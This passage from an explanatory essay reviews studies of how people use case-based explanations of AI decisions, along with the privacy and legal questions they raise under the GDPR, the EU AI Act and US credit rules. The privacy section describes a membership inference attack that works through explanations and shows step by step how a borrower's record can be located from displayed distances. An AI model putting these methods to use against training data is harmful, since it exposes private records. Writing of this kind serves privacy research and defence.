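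| Built-in concepts, as in Steerling-8B | One output | Yes for the concepts' contributions, but a remainder stays unexplained | Strengthen or weaken a concept | A special training run with labelled text, and possibly some accuracy |

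## What happens when people are shown the cases

A bank that uses k-NN can show its loan officers exactly which cases produced a decision. To find out whether such displays help, researchers have run experiments that measured four different outcomes:

- whether people like the explanation, or think the decision fair
- whether they can predict what the model will decide
- whether they make better decisions
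- whether they notice when the model is wrong

A display can do well on one of these and badly on another. A loan officer who likes seeing the neighbours might trust the program more and approve its mistakes along with its good decisions.

### Early studies that went against examples

*Position* (Dodge, 2022) gathers the evidence against explaining decisions by similar cases, starting with an experiment by Binns and colleagues (2018). They asked people how fair they found automated decisions on matters such as loans. One kind of explanation described a similar past customer, such as Claire, a 38-year-old driver who had an accident the year after she took out insurance. The others gave statistics about groups, listed the factors behind the decision, or described what change would have altered it.

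People consistently rated the decision as less appropriate and the process as less fair when they read about a similar customer than when they read what change would have altered the decision. In the loan scenario, they also found the outcome less deserved. These differences appeared mainly when the same person saw several kinds of explanation, so a bank that used only one kind might not notice them.

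In 2019 Dodge and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. A typical case-based explanation stated that the training data contained ten people identical to the defendant, six of whom had reoffended. Participants judged this kind of explanation the least fair of the four. One objected that the program had compared the defendant with only 22 people, and that little more than half of them had reoffended.

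The model had not counted those people's outcomes to reach its prediction. For 16 per cent of the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the decision. k-NN with equal votes can't produce this contradiction in a yes/no decision if the display includes every voter, because the decision is the majority outcome. Weighting votes by distance can produce it. With B deleted from the loan file, the weighted vote still gave Q the loan, although two of the three neighbours had defaulted.

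Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) measured people's decisions rather than their opinions, comparing explanations by rules, explanations by examples and no explanation. Neither kind of explanation improved people's performance, and both persuaded people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong.

### Dodge's case against case-based explanation

Dodge concludes from this record and three further arguments that explaining a model by similar cases is a bad idea unless the model is k-NN or something like it.

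His claim that people dislike such explanations now looks too strong. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 10 of the 26 participants preferred examples, 11 preferred feature scores and five had no preference. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) cites a survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues in which people strongly preferred examples, as long as the examples looked similar to the query. People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. Of the 11 people in Chen and colleagues' study who preferred feature scores, seven made better decisions with examples.

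Dodge next argues that the same distance between two cases can be irrelevant in one part of the data and decisive in another. In the loan file, raising income from 49,000 to 51,000 changes nothing for an applicant with two missed payments but turns a refusal into a loan for an applicant with three. Distances are even less trustworthy when the data omits something important. If the bank had recorded only incomes, Q's three nearest cases would have been D, A and E, all within 2,000 of Q's income, and the bank would have refused the loan. In chess, by contrast, the data can describe the position completely. Dodge accepts that missing features probably harm every kind of explanation but expects them to harm distance-based explanations most. The argument applies fully to k-NN, because its distances also determine the decision.

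Dodge also argues that a few cases, good or bad, are weak evidence about whether a system is fit for its purpose, because even a classifier that is right 99.9 per cent of the time gets some cases wrong. Similar cases describe the context of a decision without justifying it. He compares them to Willie Sutton's answer when someone asked why he robbed banks: "That's where the money is." The argument is persuasive about the model as a whole. But the neighbours and the deletion test are strong evidence for a reviewer with a much narrower question, such as whether a clerk's error decided Q's application.

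Finally, people who receive explanations can be shown the cases only if the training data is available and they are allowed to see it. Privacy concerns may prevent this.

Dodge concedes in a footnote that explanations by cases are sound for k-NN, though his other criticisms may still apply. He regards this as a small exception because few people use the method. k-NN could account for at most 3.3 per cent of the answers in a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He also notes that there was little evidence either way, since Keane and Kenny had reviewed 1,102 papers on explaining models by examples and found fewer than five with adequate tests on users.

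### When examples helped people catch mistakes

Chen and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence in favour of examples. Half the participants saw nine details about a person, such as age, occupation and working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read a short biography and guessed which of five professions the person had.

Each participant judged 16 people without help, then judged the same 16 again after seeing a random forest's predictions. For eight of them, the display also showed LIME scores for the features. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar people in the training data, with the true answer and the forest's prediction for each. The researchers deliberately included many of the forest's mistakes, so it was right about only 62.5 per cent of the people.

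| Task | Alone | With feature scores | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, participants were more accurate than they had been alone and more accurate than the forest. Copying the true answer of the most similar person can't explain this, since it would have given them 63 per cent on incomes and 60 per cent on professions. However, each figure for examples comes from 13 people who judged eight cases each. Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory, and the gain on incomes narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The participants were also unusual, since 42 per cent considered themselves experts in machine learning.

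A program picked the two people on the screen by straight-line distance after the forest had made its decision. The forest had not used them, and they might not have shared a leaf with the query in any tree.

Most of the examples' advantage over feature scores came from cases where the forest was wrong. In each condition, participants faced 78 wrong predictions. Participants shown feature scores judged 31 of these cases correctly on their own but only 16 after seeing the prediction. For those shown examples, the number fell from 38 to 34. Participants shown examples therefore gave up fewer correct answers, though the examples didn't improve their accuracy on these cases.

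Chen and colleagues' counts also show when the examples worked:

| Forest's predictions for the two similar people | Number of displays | Participant's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 9 |

Whenever the forest was wrong about both similar people, it was also wrong about the query, so two wrong predictions were a reliable warning. Participants noticed this and felt more confident about overruling the forest. Without that warning, they got only 14 of 55 cases right. The forest's record on similar people seems to have helped most, although some participants also learned from the examples themselves. One switched from "psychologist" to "teacher" after noticing that a biography mentioned the same organisation as one of the examples.

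A bank that uses k-NN could add such a record to its display by holding out each neighbour in turn and showing whether the program predicts its outcome correctly. For Q, all three predictions are right, so the officer would get no warning.

### When examples made people too trusting

Casolin and colleagues' results were less favourable. Their 274 participants, mostly psychology students and online workers, used reference pictures to identify the bird species in 12 photos. After each answer, they saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestions were right for seven of the 12 photos. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw either the photo with its important areas highlighted by SHAP, two similar training photos, or similar training photos with highlights.

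A neural network had made the suggestions, and a program then searched for the training photos that the network represented most similarly to the one being identified. So these examples, too, had not been used directly to produce the answer. The display didn't show their true species or the network's predictions for them, because Casolin and colleagues wanted the two kinds of explanation to contain about the same amount of information.

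The researchers measured how often people who started with a wrong answer accepted a correct suggestion from the AI system, and how often people who started with a right answer rejected a wrong suggestion. Someone who was at first wrong about four photos that the system got right, and switched to its answer on two of them, would score 50 per cent on the first measure.

| What people saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
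|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted areas | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photos | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar photos with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Taken together, the two groups that saw similar photos accepted more good advice than the group that saw only highlights, but rejected less bad advice than people who got no explanation. None of the explanations improved final accuracy over the suggestion alone. When a network mistakes a jay for a cardinal and the screen shows two photos of cardinals, the mistake can look reasonable.

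### Whether people use the explanation at all

An increase in accuracy doesn't prove that people learned something from the examples. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. These are the gains in accuracy compared with people who had no explanation:

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
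|---|---|---|
| LIME scores as coloured words | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two most similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Randomly coloured words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

Random colours contain no information about the review, yet they helped almost as much as the similar reviews, so most of the gain from examples may not have come from their content. Perhaps any additional material made people read more carefully.

Guo and colleagues suggest working out how much an explanation could possibly help before testing it on people:

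potential gain = accuracy of an ideal decision maker who sees the input − accuracy of one who doesn't

Suppose half of the reviews are deceptive. Someone who never reads them gets 50 per cent right. If an ideal reader would get 90 per cent right, the potential gain is 40 percentage points. If people already get 85 per cent right on their own, an explanation can raise their accuracy by at most five points.

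They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for the ideal decision maker, because a program computed it from the input and the prediction, and the decision maker already has both. An explanation can therefore help only people who miss something in the input. When the explanation consists of examples, this result depends on the strong assumption that the ideal decision maker already knows how inputs and outcomes are generally related. A new loan officer doesn't, and could learn some of this from the outcomes of similar borrowers.

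People judging hotel reviews on their own achieved only about a fifth of the potential gain, so help could have made a large difference. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people decided whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation, none based on similar cases, changed their accuracy by no more than two points, and the explanations contained little that people had not already noticed. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

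Some people barely look at explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict whether university students would drop out. They analysed data from 283 people, who each made 15 predictions and could revise each one after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Most also saw feature scores, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 per cent of those who received it did not follow it.

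The test was harsh because it came with the easiest student in the set and the suggestion always matched what the participant had already chosen. But people also spent less than five seconds on the AI system's advice in 44.8 per cent of all cases. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent, about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

In a study by Spillner and colleagues, which didn't test examples, participants spent 46 per cent less time on the advice when it agreed with their own first choice. This is worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to check cases. A loan officer who already wants to lend to Q might likewise never open A's file, where a wrong label would reverse the decision. Chen and colleagues asked their participants to think aloud, and they acknowledge that people who work silently may pay less attention.

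### Adjusting each example towards the query

Even an attentive reader may not know what to make of a similar case that differs from the query in several ways at once. Property valuers handle this problem by starting from the sale prices of comparable houses and adjusting each price for that house's differences from the one they are valuing. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts this practice to explain a trained model.

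The program begins with a house that has already sold and changes its attributes, preferably one at a time, until it matches the house in question. The model's predictions determine how much each change adds to the price or takes off it. To keep the path readable, the program fits a chain of straight-line segments to those predictions, and within each segment

price = constant + sum of (weight × attribute)

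It chooses the segments by balancing five aims: matching the model's predictions, changing few attributes at each step, changing each attribute only once, avoiding reversals, and keeping the price steps about equal. The last four make the path easier to follow but can make it less faithful to the model.

In one of the paper's examples, the house in question has 910 square feet of living area, is in condition 4 and lies 2.34 miles from the centre of town. A comparable house sold for $600,000. These are the adjustments, in thousands of dollars:

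| Change to the comparable house | Effect on price | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| None (actual sale price) | – | 600.0 |
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −76.8 | 523.2 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +2.8 | 525.9 |
| Distance from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +44.8 | 570.7 |

The same procedure takes a second house from $710,000 to $662,300. The program then averages the two results, weighting the first house at 46 per cent and the second, which is slightly more similar, at 54 per cent. The final estimate is $620,200.

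These steps show a reader something about the model that the two sale prices would not. Moving the house 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to town adds almost $45,000, and a valuer would probably want to know why. However, the estimate differs from the model's own price for the house, which was only $504,600. The display also shows that the model priced both comparable houses below their sale prices, by 7.6 and 11.3 per cent, so a reader has some reason to suspect that $504,600 is too low.

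The model doesn't look up sold houses to make its predictions, so the comparable houses explain it after the fact. But the steps could also be useful for k-NN, which copies old outcomes without adapting them. A loan officer might wonder why Q got a loan when C, one of Q's neighbours, defaulted. Lowering C's income from 45,000 to 40,000 would still lead to a refusal, but also reducing the missed payments from three to two would lead to a loan. The officer can then see that the third missed payment separates the two.

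Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 330 people, who estimated house prices or salaries using one to four comparable cases. Participants gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value. One group saw the cases without adjustments, one saw a linear regression fitted to them, one saw a single linear adjustment for each attribute, and one saw the step-by-step adjustments. The last group made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three, which did about equally well. Errors were larger with four cases than with three, possibly because four were too many to take in.

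The experiment shows that step-by-step adjustments worked better than the alternatives tested, but it can't show whether examples help at all, because every group saw them. Every group also saw an estimate, and the step-by-step method produced the most accurate estimates in the researchers' computer tests. Some participants may therefore have done better just because they relied on a better number. The paper presents the results as evidence that people understood the model's decisions better, but participants estimated real prices and salaries, not the model's predictions.

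The method also takes a lot of effort to follow. In a smaller study with 25 students, several found the full set of steps overwhelming, and one said he became too lazy to open them after a few cases. Five property professionals liked changing one attribute at a time, which resembles how they work. One warned that the imaginary houses in the intermediate steps have no market price and could add uncertainty.

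### Why the results conflict

Examples helped people in Chen and colleagues' experiment and misled them in Casolin and colleagues'. Faithfulness doesn't explain the difference, because the examples in both experiments came from outside the model's computation. Kulesza and colleagues' music recommender did use neighbouring cases, but it combined them with decision trees, so that experiment can't isolate the effect of seeing the cases that determined a decision.

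A better explanation is what the display showed about each example. Chen and colleagues included the true answer and the model's prediction, so people could see where the model had failed before, while Casolin and colleagues left both out. Chen and colleagues also point to a third study, by Wang and Yin, in which examples were no better than feature scores. Its display used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so people could not see where it had failed. The three studies differ in other ways too, so confirming this explanation would require running the same task with and without the true answer and the model's prediction for each example.

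If this explanation is right, it is a problem for k-NN. The contradictions that Dodge counts against examples as justifications are similar to what Chen and colleagues' participants used to catch mistakes. When each neighbour has an equal vote, most of a k-NN program's neighbours always agree with its answer, even when the answer is wrong. A perfectly faithful list of neighbours could therefore persuade people to accept a mistake, as the bird photos did. The bank would have to draw the officer's attention to other signs of a possible mistake, such as a 2 to 1 vote, distant neighbours or a neighbour whose own outcome the program would have predicted wrongly.

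The task matters as well. The participants who gave examples low ratings were judging whether a decision about a person was fair. A defendant can reasonably object to being judged by what 22 strangers did, but hardly anyone minds if a valuer prices a house by what similar houses sold for. Examples also help little when people can already do the task well without them, as with the product reviews.

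The evidence on expertise is mixed. The five weakest participants in Chen and colleagues' study improved from 43.8 to 52.5 per cent with examples. In Casolin and colleagues' study, the kind of explanation affected how people used the advice only among those who were already good at the task. Casolin and colleagues also cite research by Morrison and colleagues in which bird experts were more easily misled than others when a wrong suggestion came with convincing examples.

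### Predicting what the model will do

The gains in accuracy don't show that people understood how the model behaves in general. In the second part of their experiment, Casolin and colleagues hid the AI system's suggestion for four new photos and asked participants to guess it from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong but both similar photos showed the suggested species, people who saw those photos guessed the suggestion about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlights. This is unsurprising, because two photos of cardinals make "cardinal" the obvious guess. Casolin and colleagues question whether the task measured understanding, because people could tell what the AI system had suggested without knowing why.

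*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which takes the explanation away, with 236 people and a model that predicts house prices. While participants practised with the model's predictions, one group received no explanation, one received feature scores, one received single counterfactuals, and one received counterfactuals that gave a range of values. For the applicant R, who was refused a loan, a single counterfactual might be "an income of 50,100", and a range would be "any income above 50,000".

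While the predictions and explanations were on the screen, the group that saw ranges estimated prices better than the group with no explanation. Participants then had to guess what the model would predict for new houses, without seeing predictions or explanations, and no group did significantly better than the others. Röber and colleagues conclude that explanations may help people interpret single predictions without enabling them to reproduce the model's decisions.

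They didn't show stored cases, so their result doesn't settle the question for k-NN. Van der Waa and colleagues did compare examples with rules, and reported that only rules improved people's understanding of the system, and only slightly. They attributed the weak results for both to each explanation covering a single decision rather than the reasoning behind the system.

A direct test for k-NN would be easy to set up. Researchers could show people the neighbours behind a few dozen decisions, including those on Q and R, then remove the display and ask what the bank would do with S, who earns 61,000 and has missed three payments. Participants who had concluded that three missed payments lead to refusal would get S wrong, even if they had read every neighbour correctly.

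## Who may see the cases, and what the law asks to be explained

A bank's cases are its customers' financial records, which it cannot show as freely as researchers can show bird photos. To let R check why she was refused a loan, the bank would have to show her the incomes, missed payments and outcomes of A, C and D. Whether it may show them can depend on who is asking. In an example from Dodge, a robot botches a delivery to Alice, who might want to know about its earlier deliveries to other people. What she may be told depends on whether she is a customer or one of the robot's developers.

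### What a neighbour's record gives away

Removing the names may not make the cases anonymous. Dodge warns that a combination of details such as gender, race, birth date and area can identify someone indirectly. In the loan file, two numbers might be enough. Suppose R works with C and knows that he earns 45,000 and has a loan from the same bank. If she sees a neighbouring case with that income, she will probably conclude that C missed three payments and defaulted. If she didn't know that he had borrowed there, the matching record would suggest that too. In a case base of cancer patients, knowing that someone is in the file would reveal an illness.

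Even if the bank hides the features and shows only each neighbour's case number, outcome and distance, R can still locate C if she knows the distance measure. Her own application, with an income of 43,000 and three missed payments, is 0.20 from C. She then submits an invented application with an income of 50,000 and the same missed payments, which is 0.50 from C. On the bank's scale the two applications are 0.70 apart, exactly the sum of their distances from C, so C must lie on the line between them, with an income of 45,000 and three missed payments.

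Counterfactuals don't show cases, but they can also reveal information about them. R's income threshold of 50,000 is halfway between D's income and F's, so someone who knows how the program works and that D earns 39,000 can work out that F earns 61,000.

In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) measured a related risk for trained models. They used LIME scores and counterfactuals for a membership inference attack, an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Training records may lie farther than others from the point where the model's decision changes, and an attacker can use either kind of explanation to estimate that distance. The attacker first needs some records whose membership is already known, to decide what distance suggests that a record was in the training data. About 100 worked best, but 30 could be enough. After that, the attack takes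 one query per person, so limiting the number of queries gives little protection.

The highest success rate in tests on four tabular and two image datasets was 0.95, which was not typical. Hamdache and colleagues cite a warning by Carlini and colleagues that average success rates can hide how well an attack works when it must avoid false alarms. An earlier attack by Shokri and colleagues found no useful signal in LIME's explanations, so a type of explanation that resists one attack may not resist a later one. The new tests didn't include lists of neighbours, where an attacker has less to infer because every displayed case is in the file.

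### What the remedies cost

Showing the cases only to an auditor doesn't make the explanation any less faithful. The auditor can run every check on the real records, but R has to trust the auditor's conclusion. She also can't point out something the auditor doesn't know, such as that C, who works at the same factory as she does, defaulted during a strike there.

The bank could instead show the cases in less detail, for example by giving incomes in bands of 10,000. D and E then look identical, so R can't tell which of them voted on her application. She can still recount the vote, and the figures she sees are true, though less precise. But A and C can still be singled out, because A is the only borrower in the file who earns between 40,000 and 50,000 and missed two payments, and C is the only one in that band who missed three. Adding random amounts to the displayed figures would hide people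 better, but R would then be checking false records.

The bank could go further and replace its six borrowers with two synthetic ones, the average of those who repaid and the average of those who defaulted, and set k to 1. Q, R and S would get the same decisions as before, but an applicant with three missed payments and an income of 52,000, who would get a loan under the full file, would be refused. As with a condensed file, the synthetic cases are a faithful explanation only if the bank also decides from them. Otherwise, R sees borrowers who don't exist and played no part in the decision.

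Synthetic cases aren't automatically private either. The average defaulter, for example, earns about 40,667. If D and E tell each other their incomes, they can use that average to calculate that the third defaulter earns 45,000.

A group summary such as "two of the three most similar borrowers defaulted" reports the vote exactly, but R can't check any part of it. "All three borrowers who missed three or more payments defaulted" is more informative, but the program never used that fact. It lent to S despite three missed payments. This second summary also reveals the outcome for anyone known to have missed that many payments.

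### The EU judgment on credit scores

Several laws require reasons, so banks can't avoid these problems by explaining nothing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company must explain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and sent her a score indicating very good credit.

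The court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the customer's own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let the customer verify all this, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. A customer could use such a list to look for people with similar data but different scores. She would need other people's records for that, whether or not the company used k-NN.

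The Court of Justice held that she has a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The right therefore covers the single decision and the general procedure, but it does not require whole-model transparency, because the company only has to explain how the procedure turned her data into her result.

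The Court ruled out two kinds of answer: a complex mathematical formula on its own, and a detailed description of every step. A bank that sent R its whole case base, the distance measure and the value of k would probably fail for the same reason, although nothing would be missing. A bare list of three neighbours would be short enough, but it wouldn't tell R which of her data the program used or how. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The bank might therefore write to R:

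> We compared your income and missed payments with those of past borrowers. We lend if at least two of the three most similar borrowers repaid, but two of the three most similar to you defaulted. We would have approved your application if you had missed two payments instead of three, or if your income had been just above 50,000.

A national court would still have to decide whether this is enough. The letter gives R reasons without showing anyone's record, but she can't use it to find out whether C really defaulted.

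If a company believes that an explanation would include other people's data or trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't decide this in advance. An Austrian provision did so by generally denying access where it would compromise a trade secret. For example, an authority might inspect C's file and let R see all, part or none of it.

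Before the judgment, Advocate General Richard de la Tour advised the Court of Justice of the European Union that there was no general duty to hand over other people's data, but that anonymised examples of similar cases could help a customer understand a decision. He also wanted the information to be complete enough for her to verify that the method led to the result. The Court's final answer doesn't repeat either point. A list of neighbours would be more useful for verifying a decision than for understanding it.

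The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right might not apply at a bank where loan officers make their own decisions.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*). If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of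 the decision.

This right mostly concerns the single decision. The bank would have to tell R whether the program decided her application or only advised a loan officer, and what the decision was based on. It wouldn't have to describe how the program treats other applicants. The three neighbours could be part of the answer, since their votes produced the program's output, but "three similar borrowers" would hardly count as the main elements of the decision unless the bank also said how they were similar.

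It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Union amended it in July 2026 to postpone the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 isn't in those sections, and the amendments don't change it, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

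For systems already in use before the high-risk rules take effect, the amended Act applies to private companies only if the design later changes significantly. A k-NN program's decisions can change whenever the bank adds a loan to the file, even if nobody touches the code. It is unclear whether a growing case base could ever count as a significant change in design. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so R might have to use the GDPR instead.

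### Specific reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to state the principal ones. A lender can't just say that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The duty covers only the individual decision. A lender doesn't have to describe its general procedure or, according to the official commentary on the regulation, explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

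The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in 2022 that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the Act itself requires specific reasons.

Telling R "You resembled three earlier borrowers, and two of them defaulted" would be accurate, but it names no factor in her application. She also can't act on it, because she can't change what C and D did. The regulation requires reasons like "number of missed payments" or "income", which a k-NN program never produces by itself.

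The bank then has to decide which of the two was the principal reason, and the answer depends on its method. With the six stored loans as comparison cases, R's SHAP scores are −0.42 for missed payments and −0.08 for income, so missed payments look about five times as important. But her closest counterfactual changes her income. The official commentary doesn't require a particular method for choosing the reasons behind a credit score, so a bank could probably defend either method. Naming both factors would be safer and would tell R more.
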